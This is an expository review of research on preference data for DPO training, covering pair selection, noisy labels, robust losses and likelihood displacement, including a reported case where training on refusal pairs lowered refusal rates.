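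The table also contains a case of delta learning. Xiao and colleagues report that no pairing left the model worse than before training, so its starting score must have been about 25 or below. Pairs whose preferred response was only average for the model still raised the score to 38.8, and pairs whose preferred response was below average raised it to 32.2.

The other three models show broadly the same pattern, with some exceptions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, raising quality at a fixed gap of two standard deviations helped at first and then hurt.

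Surprisingly, rejecting the lowest-scoring response (top row) gave a result five points lower than rejecting the one at −2 SD, though the difference was under one point for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The training loss was lowest for the pairs with the widest gap, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A model can learn to avoid an obviously broken response without learning much about good ones.

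To fix this, they use the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. With 400 samples, this scored 49.1, compared with 42.0 for the usual method. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. For a normal distribution, it is closer to 1.2 below on average, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters.

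He and colleagues found that large gaps did more harm. They rated responses from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 9 and grouped the pairs by the gap in rating. Pairs with gaps of 2 or 3 points gave the best results. Their average score over six benchmarks was 1.29 higher than for gaps of 1 point and 5.42 higher than for gaps of 4 or more. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues saw comparable harm from wide gaps.

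The make-up of the data may explain this. One model in the pool, Phi-3-mini, had an average rating of 3.6, while every other model averaged above 5. Phi-3-mini probably wrote a large share of the rejected responses in the pairs with the widest rating gaps, so the trained model may have learned to avoid the traits of Phi-3-mini's responses in particular.

He and colleagues agree with Pan and colleagues about quality. With the mix of gaps held constant, pairs whose preferred response was rated 8 or 9 beat those whose preferred response was rated 6 or below by 9.35 points. When they applied their improvements one at a time to an ordinary dataset of 14,000 pairs, moderate gaps added 0.45 points and higher ratings only another 1.36. Most ordinary datasets already contain many decent responses, so the contrast between the best and worst groups overstates what a developer would gain by selecting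 for quality.

### The prompt sets the range of responses

If a prompt is vague or incomplete, even a good model may give no useful response, in which case no pair chosen from its responses will be good. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sampled several responses to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts and found that clearer prompts raised the reward of both the best and the worst response.

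They therefore rewrote the prompts. The model under training answered each prompt twice, and if the worse answer's reward fell below a set threshold, GPT-4o criticised the prompt on points such as clarity and completeness and then revised it. Each prompt could go through this process up to three times. The threshold was high enough that at least 70% of the prompts must have qualified for revision.

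After DPO on data with the weak prompts repaired, Llama-3-8B scored 18.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.9 for the original prompts. Mistral-7B improved less, from 13.0 to 14.6. Discarding weak prompts by filtering on reward instead lowered Llama's score to 9.0, so those prompts evidently still had some value.

A better prompt improves both responses, so this result fits the finding that quality matters at a given gap. But the rewriting also changed the tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of response quality. Human raters judged that only 88.4% of the revised prompts kept their original intent.

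He and colleagues gave each prompt to five models and preferred prompts on which the ratings of the responses varied little. On average, this scored 2.2 points higher than selecting prompts that two large models had rated as high quality. The method is compatible with their advice to use rating gaps of 2 or 3 points, because five ratings with a variance of 1.5, their upper limit, typically span almost 3 points. Selecting for low variance mainly excludes prompts on which some models fail completely.

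The benefit of rewriting is less certain when the model keeps generating new training data as it improves. Lee and colleagues tried rewriting with three such methods. The plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.4% to 25.5% with one method but fell slightly, from 11.8% to 11.5%, with another.

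## Wrong labels, incidental differences and the filtering of pairs

Geng and colleagues labelled preference pairs by model size. About one in five of these labels disagreed with GPT-4o's judgement, but training on the labelled pairs still improved the model. Wrong labels can nevertheless do serious damage, and how much depends on which pairs are mislabelled and what else differs between the two responses.

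### What a reversed label does

If a labeller marks the worse response as preferred, DPO makes its usual update with the two responses swapped. The reversed label also flips the sign of the margin, which changes the weight on the pair.

Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the better response by 10 nats relative to the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, reversing the label raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.27 to 0.73. At 30 nats, the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The more strongly the policy favours the better response, the more strongly a wrong label pushes it towards the worse one. Pairs that the policy has not yet learned also have low margins, and therefore higher weights, so the weight does not distinguish a difficult pair from a mislabelled one.

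Correct labels on similar pairs limit the damage from wrong ones. If 20% of the labels on a group of near-identical pairs are reversed, the gradients from the correct and reversed labels cancel when $0.8\,\sigma(-u) = 0.2\,\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is beta times the margin. This gives $u = \log 4$, which at a beta of 0.1 is a margin of 13.9 nats in the right direction. But a large network can also memorise individual pairs, and so fit each wrong label separately.

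### Two corrections for random errors

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a variant called conservative DPO in 2023. It uses label smoothing, which means treating every label as slightly uncertain. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed it and proposed an alternative, robust DPO. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of reversed labels and $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ is the ordinary loss, the two versions are

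$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO adds a little of the loss for the opposite label, and robust DPO subtracts it. The table shows how each method changes the target margin, in nats, when beta is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The last column is for a pair that many people have labelled. Their true preferences split 73 to 27, so the correct margin is 10, but random errors have reversed 20% of the labels.

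| Loss | Weight on a pair | Target margin, one label | Target margin, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-u)$ | No limit | 5.7 |
| Conservative DPO | $\sigma(-u) - 0.2$ | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Robust DPO | $\sigma(-u) + 0.33$ | No limit | 10.0 |

With one label per pair, conservative DPO stops the margin from growing past 13.9 nats, whereas ordinary DPO would let it grow without limit. Above that point, the update shrinks the margin. With many labels per pair, conservative DPO overcorrects, because label errors have already moved the recorded split from 73:27 to 64:36 and its label smoothing moves the split even closer to even.

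Robust DPO recovers the correct margin because its loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the loss on clean labels. But its weight never falls below 0.33, so on a pair with a single label it keeps pushing the margin up no matter how large the margin already is, even when the label is wrong. The method therefore depends on label errors cancelling out across many pairs.

Both methods assume that every label has the same chance of being reversed. Robust DPO also needs an accurate value for $\varepsilon$, whereas conservative DPO can use $\varepsilon$ just as a cap on confidence. Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. *RE-PO* lists causes such as inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and low-effort answers, all of which vary between annotators. Another variant, *DPO-PRO*, penalises overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

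Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and reversing 40% of the labels at random. On these labels, ordinary DPO had a mean reward of 0.88 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.99 when it was trained on clean labels. Robust DPO reached 0.99 and conservative DPO 0.83. Real labelling errors would not match the method's assumption as exactly as these artificial ones did.

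On real dialogue data, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the SFT model by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. The team chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ because it worked best for robust DPO, then used the same value for conservative DPO, so the comparison favours robust DPO. In their theory, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

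Some published estimates of the harm are far higher. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise at 20–40% of labels, and one that found 10% more noise could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The film-review model lost much less at 40% noise, so the damage evidently varies a lot with the task.

### Auditing the public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the reward model FsfairX to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference data, the preferred response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a set of programming pairs whose rejected responses contain deliberately inserted bugs.

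The share of wrong labels may be lower than 20–30%, because the reward model also makes errors. Suppose the labels and the reward model disagree on 25% of pairs and make errors independently. If the reward model is wrong on 15% of pairs, about 14% of the labels are wrong. If it is wrong on 25%, every label could be right. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts some disagreement on close pairs, since a response that most people prefer still loses some individual comparisons. Other pairs have no right answer. In some UltraFeedback pairs, GPT-4 gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

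A second reward model, Skywork, produced a similar spread of score differences on two of the datasets, but the two models' scores may contradict the labels on different pairs. FsfairX is also not fully independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback. The audit shows that the labels and the reward model scores, both imperfect measures of preference, often conflict. Only new human judgements of the disputed pairs could show which is usually right.

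Removing the disputed pairs seems to help a little. On HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, keeping only pairs whose order the reward model confirmed raised the benchmark average by 0.7 points for an 8B Llama model and 0.4 for a 7B Qwen model. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the order of a pair is a better signal than the size of its gap. But if HelpSteer3 resembles the other datasets, the reward model also confirmed the order of nearly all the pairs with wide gaps. The loss would then come from discarding many good pairs with smaller gaps, not from wrong labels.

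They also combined the five datasets into a filtered mixture, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data. The Llama model averaged 56.0 over 14 benchmarks with UltraMix, compared with 54.0 with the Tülu 3 data. The first version of UltraMix, which already excluded every disputed pair and most poor prompts, scored 54.2. Most of the gain came from then adding 20,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics, programming and instruction following, to restore the balance of tasks. This step also improved the Qwen model more than the initial filtering did.

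### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Even a correct label doesn't show why one response was preferred. The preferred response may be more accurate, but it may also cover a different topic, use more headings or come from a different model. Training affects the probability of every token in both responses, so the policy can learn any difference that regularly accompanies the label. Style and length are the best-studied examples.

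Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure how much of the difference between two responses is useful. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward, $\Delta e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $\Delta p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The average reward gaps in the paper's datasets were only 0.01 to 0.04. In that range the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the gap, so in practice DCRM measures the quality gap per unit of total difference.

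They compared three types of dataset, all with UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, one model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In the second, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B wrote one response each, and the reward model chose between them. The third used the same responses as the second but always labelled Gemma's as preferred, because Gemma is the stronger model. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so they are not comparable with the earlier scores.

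| Source of responses | Label | DCRM for Llama 2 (×10⁻⁵) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | | | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Model being trained | Reward model | 4.54 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma | Reward model | 2.87 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral | Reward model | 1.59 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 1.13 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Always Gemma | 0.43 | 13.3 | 10.3 |

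The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same responses. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher about 70% of the time, so the fixed rule reversed roughly 30% of the labels. Llama 3.2's score fell by half, to well below where it started, but Llama 2's fell by less than a point.

Unlike the random errors in the film-review test, these reversals all favoured Gemma's responses. When the reward model chose the labels, a policy could lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.611 just by learning to favour text that resembles Gemma's. With fixed labels, the same shortcut could bring the loss close to zero without the policy learning anything about quality. Huang and Goyal found that Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for instance, and that such features appeared in the trained model's output.

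Geng and colleagues also labelled pairs by model strength, yet their models improved. Their two Qwen models came from the same family and probably wrote in similar styles, so the policy had less to learn besides quality. Their labels were also somewhat more accurate. No experiment has tested these two explanations separately.

Across all the trained models, the correlation between a dataset's DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59. The difference in log-probability alone correlated almost as strongly, at −0.55. The highest DCRM values mostly belong to responses that the model wrote itself, which may have other advantages, so the correlation does not show that a high DCRM causes the improvement.

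Choosing pairs by DCRM is a more direct test. From the same five Mistral responses per prompt, picking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest reward gap raised Llama 2's score from 15.5 to 17.4 and Llama 3.2's from 19.4 to 21.7. When the pairs came from Llama 2's own responses, choosing by DCRM made almost no difference. Dropping the edit distance from the formula in that setting raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.4 to 24.0 but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Dropping the reward gap cut the AlpacaEval score to 14.8, because the model learns very little from two nearly identical responses of equal quality.

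### Building cleaner pairs

A developer can edit one response to produce the other instead of searching for responses that happen to be similar. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this called CLAIR. The model being trained writes the rejected response, and GPT-4-turbo makes small improvements to it to produce the preferred one. Before the first edit, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so those tokens cancel out of the margin and its gradient. After the first edit, the contexts differ, so shared tokens cancel only approximately.

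In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a table of five restaurants and says that two are in Paris, when three are. The revision corrects the number and keeps the outline. It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and drops the closing question, so even a minimal edit introduces some incidental differences. Over the whole dataset, the original and revised responses shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for pairs of the model's own answers and 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer from scratch.

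CLAIR gave the best results of the four datasets compared. Training on its 32,000 pairs improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 7.65% on the benchmark MixEval-Hard. However, this training replaced the DPO loss with one that controls whether each response's probability rises or falls, so the figure does not measure what CLAIR adds to DPO. Highly similar responses can also make DPO lower the probability of the preferred one, which the next section discusses.

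*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and several models supply 20 answers to each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores every answer from 1 to 10 twice, once for meeting the criterion and once, without being shown the criterion, for overall quality. The method keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion score between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations higher for overall quality.

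For each remaining pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the gap in the criterion score and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality. The method keeps pairs whose attribution ratio, $\Delta_A / \max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)$, is at least 0.6, and ranks them by this ratio times $\Delta_B$, which equals the smaller of the two gaps. A pair with a gap of 4 on both scores has a ratio of 1, even if clearer writing explains the whole difference in overall quality. The ratio removes pairs that barely differ on the criterion, but a high ratio does not prove that the criterion produced the preference.

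Training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of these pairs raised its AlpacaEval score from 57.0 to 68.6, compared with 66.5 for training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. On a creative writing benchmark, the model scored 74.5 with these pairs and 59.0 with HelpSteer3. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two datasets have different prompts and responses, so the advantage may not come from the criteria. Wang and colleagues also report that training on pairs with high attribution ratios gave better results than training on the same number with low ratios, which is better evidence for the selection method.

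### Choosing pairs for a particular model

A reward model gives a pair the same score whichever model trains on it, though the pair's value can depend on that model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that if the preferred response deserves 8 out of 10, making that response more likely could harm a model that normally writes answers worth 9.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to measure how a preference pair's value depends on the model being trained. A pair's score is the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. A positive score means that a small training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. Both gradients come from the model being trained, so the scores change with the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the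 same pair can help one model and harm another.

They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the low-influence pairs raised the loss on test pairs. With the high-influence pairs, the test loss fell at first and then rose, a sign of overfitting. The middle third worked best. They attribute this to noise in the validation labels, which means that a pair that matches them very closely is not necessarily a good one. The test set had only 300 pairs and came from the same dataset, so its labels are noisy too.

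Computing the scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with 1 billion parameters. An approximation took five minutes. It combines the policy's current margin on a pair with the difference between the pair's loss under the policy and its loss under a second model trained on the validation data. Training on the 50–64% of pairs it selected improved win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data.

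All these methods choose among pairs that already have labels. In online DPO, where the model keeps writing new responses during training, a developer can also choose which pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) compared random choice with an active method that picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. For Qwen3-1.7B, the active method did no better than random choice when a strong reward model was the judge, and worse when GPT-5-mini was. It also took about 20 times as long per round.

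The exception was Gemma-2B, trained to be harmless. With random pairs, its average on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, mostly because some runs collapsed, but the average hardly changed with active selection. Win rates did not improve meaningfully in either case. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a better method might still beat random choice.

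Their result is compatible with the gains from filtering. In online DPO both responses come from the same model, which removes differences between authors before any selection. Active selection also happens before labelling, so it cannot remove wrong labels. This method may even make them more harmful, because it favours pairs that the policy already orders with confidence, where a wrong label gets the largest weight.

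## When training lowers the probability of the preferred response

DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when the label is correct and the two responses clearly differ in quality. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement, which they defined as training that reduces the loss but lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses from its starting value.

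Probabilities sum to one, so other responses gain whatever the two responses in the pair lose. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are just as good, for instance because they give the same answer in different words. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the responses are much worse, such as harmful answers that replace refusals. A developer cannot tell from the loss curve which kind is happening.

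### A single prompt with one-word answers

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to small models, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested for it in a much simpler setting. They took prompts that ask whether the model would make a certain statement and used single tokens as responses, with "No" preferred to "Never", for example. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 DPO updates on one prompt with one preference pair, then repeated this with other prompts.

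The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and the tokens whose probability had risen most since DPO began. The same text with and without a leading space counts as two different tokens.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Top gain, step 5 | Top gain, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, +0.87 | Yes with space, +0.60 |
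| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, +0.40 | No with space, +0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, +0.88 | Yes, +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No, +0.82 | No, +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes, +0.53 | yes with space, +0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure, +0.79 | Sure, +0.86 |

In the second row, five updates in favour of "No" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 40 percentage points. This increase did not last, and by step 25 "no" with a leading space had gained 90 points, so the remaining displacement was benign.

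In four of the six cases, the preferred token was more likely at the end of training than before DPO, and the fall shown in the table is from a peak during training. Those runs do not meet the paper's definition of displacement, which compares the start with the end. The early steps still matter, because ordinary training usually uses each prompt only once or a few times and may stop while the wrong answer is more likely than the preferred one.

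Displacement also occurred in models without the SFT stage, so none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for it. Each may still make it worse.

### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, a list of numbers. It has an output vector $W_z$ for every token $z$. The token's score is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

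To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. This changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$, where $W_z$ is the token's output vector. A token's score rises if its output vector points in a similar direction to this difference, even if the token isn't in the pair. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction removes much of that shared meaning.

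Suppose the vectors have just two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2), whose dot products with "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 1, −4 and 3. If the model starts at 60% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 30% for "Yes", adding half the difference to $h$ gives 42%, 0.6% and 57%. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 73 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

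In all six cases in the table, most of the real difference vector was perpendicular to the preferred token's own vector. The perpendicular part explains how unrelated or opposite words can gain probability, but its relative size is a poor predictor of how much probability the preferred token loses. In the most extreme case, "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part was about 20 times as long as the part along "No", yet that run had the smallest fall in the preferred token's probability.

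Training also changes the output vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the output vectors change, the probability of a single-token preferred response never falls. In this simple setting, displacement can happen only because the hidden vector moves.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

For responses of any length, the effect of a small DPO step on one pair has an exact form. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response's log-probability then changes in proportion to

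$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The first term is the increase in the preferred response's probability from training on that response. The second is the reduction caused by lowering the rejected response, which is large when the two gradients overlap. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, found that the overlap is typically positive. DPO gives both terms the same weight, so the preferred response's probability falls whenever the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen only if the rejected response has the larger gradient.

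Computing separate gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues therefore proposed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which needs only one pass of the model over the data. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

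The first term measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The second subtracts the similarity of the preferred response to itself, which represents the upward push on its probability. The score has the same form as the exact expression with the sign reversed, so a higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in that probability. The score is an approximation because the exact expression gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, while Razin and colleagues set them all to one, although about 30% are negative.

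To test the score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and another dataset, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. Ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs severely lowered the probability of the preferred responses, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it.

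Length may account for part of this. Hidden vectors for different responses almost always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected response is a 16-token non-answer. The paper compares CHES with two other measures of similarity, but not with the difference in length. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used a normalised version of CHES that replaces the sums with averages.

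### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

That experiment used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

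After one pass over about 370 such pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. After it was trained to prefer one of those refusals to the other, it wrote the email.

The result resembles that of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Two refusals have much in common, so subtracting one from the other can leave a direction that has little to do with refusing. The team used the largest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in the one-word experiments, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

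They then compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added to the loss an SFT term for the preferred responses. The third used human-labelled pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. The middle columns show the change in the preferred responses' log-probability, in nats.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Effect on refusals |
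|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | Large fall |
| DPO with SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 | No fall |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −27.7 | −45.7 | Larger rise than with SFT term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | No fall |

Filtering improved refusals more than the SFT term did, yet the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. Most of that probability presumably went to other refusals. A developer who watched only the preferred log-probability would have ranked the two remedies in the wrong order, so it is better to sample from the trained model and read its responses.

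Filtering also discards most of the data. Keeping 5% leaves about 18 pairs, and refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. Most of the pairs with low CHES scores contained one refusal and one harmful answer. A developer who already has refusal labels could select those pairs directly, without CHES.

### Nearly identical responses and DPO-Positive

Before Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had traced displacement to pairs with a small edit distance between the two responses, and their 2024 paper *Smaug* showed the effect in controlled settings. Displacement of this kind is a particular concern for mathematics, where a wrong solution may differ from the right one by a single digit.

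The drop comes from the tokens after the difference. Suppose both solutions continue with the same word, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the correct digit and 0.6 after the wrong one. Raising the word's log-probability in the first context pushes its score up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and lowering it in the second pushes the score down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the two hidden vectors are nearly the same, both pushes act on the same score, and the net effect is −0.3. The model becomes less likely to write that word even after the correct digit. A long solution has many such words, and the combined losses on them can outweigh the gain on the digit.

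Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_\theta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 5 and beta at 0.1, a pair with log-ratios of +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one keeps its DPO loss of 0.313, while the loss on a pair with −5 and −15 rises from the same value to 1.70. An SFT term works in a similar way but is always active. Razin and colleagues show that an SFT term with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred log-probability changes, which always pushes that log-probability up.

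Edit distance did not predict displacement when Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset. The preferred responses became more likely in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording. But UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, so few pairs are likely to differ by just a few tokens, and the finding does not refute Pal and colleagues' result. A small edit distance is still a sensible warning sign in datasets that developers build by editing responses, such as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' minimal revisions.

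### Pushing down what is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland proposed another cause in 2024, the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives four responses probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that response's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. After one large step, the probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected response lost less than one percentage point, yet the most likely response gained eight, mostly from the other two.

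*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as the main explanation for displacement. It reports that confidence in most responses falls much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate. The effect grows as the rejected response becomes less likely, which may be why displacement often appears late in training. *ACPO* (2026) found such a delay in models that handle both images and text, where the preferred response's implicit reward rose at first, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps.

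Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the preferred response up. Suppose the second response in the four-response example is the preferred one. Pushing it up lowers the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities, which exactly cancels the squeeze. The only remaining changes are a higher score for the preferred response and a lower score for the rejected one, so the preferred response must become more probable.

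The cancellation is exact only when both responses are single tokens in the same context and the hidden vector stays fixed. In longer responses the contexts differ, so some squeezing can remain. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore treats pushing down a rejected response's probability as harmless in itself, and attributes the problem to continuing to push after the response has become very unlikely.

### When a fall is expected, or even useful

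Rafailov and colleagues argued in a later paper, also from 2024, that some fall is inevitable. If SFT has already fitted the reference model perfectly to the preferred responses, their average log-probability is at its maximum, and any further change must lower it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts that the average change is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be above zero.

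The argument requires the preferred responses to follow the same distribution as the reference model's own output. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this unrealistic, because the reference model more often writes both responses in a pair. They defend the fall in the preferred response's probability on the grounds that, if the data contains only mediocre responses, a model can improve only by moving probability from them to better ones it has not seen.

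The example has three responses with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compares only the first two. (The printed version swaps the two numbers that define the rewards, which would make the third response the worst.) The policy scores each response using two features, and the second response lies exactly halfway between the other two. From the comparison of the first two, the model can learn that more of the second feature is better. If all three responses start equally likely and beta is 1, the optimal policy lowers the probability of the second, preferred response from 33% to 1% and raises that of the unseen third response to 99%.

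Song and colleagues then simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and drew preference pairs from half of them. Under DPO, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell, while the log-probability of the best response, which was not in the data, rose. The same happened under online reinforcement learning. In a second simulation, the responses had no shared features, so the data held no information about the unseen ones. DPO still made the unseen responses more likely on average, regardless of their quality.

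Whether the fall in the preferred response's probability is useful or catastrophic, the mechanism is the same. Training moves the model along the difference between the two responses and past them both. Whether this helps depends on what the difference represents. When the preferred response is consistently better in some general way, going further in that direction can improve the model, as it did with Geng and colleagues' pairs of weak responses. When both responses are refusals, the difference may be almost arbitrary. Overshooting could also explain why Geng and colleagues' pairs from two very strong models did harm.

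### Recent tests and revisions

Chen and colleagues turned the overlap condition into a remedy that works with many losses. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and $q = \|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$ the ratio of their lengths. When the overlap is positive, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

$$c\,q \;\le\; \frac{\text{weight on the rejected response}}{\text{weight on the preferred response}} \;\le\; \frac{q}{c}$$

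If $c$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.7, the ratio of weights has to lie between 0.56 and 0.875. DPO's ratio is always 1, so the probability of the preferred response falls. The paper's method, reward calibration, adjusts the two weights during training to bring the ratio into this range. It improved benchmark results in several settings. However, the condition applies to one pair at one moment, and other pairs can still interfere.

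*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on an isolated pair worked as intended but also raised the probability of similar responses outside the pair. Across a large dataset, this effect could lower the probability of some preferred responses. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen in the one-token setting even when no two pairs contradict each other.

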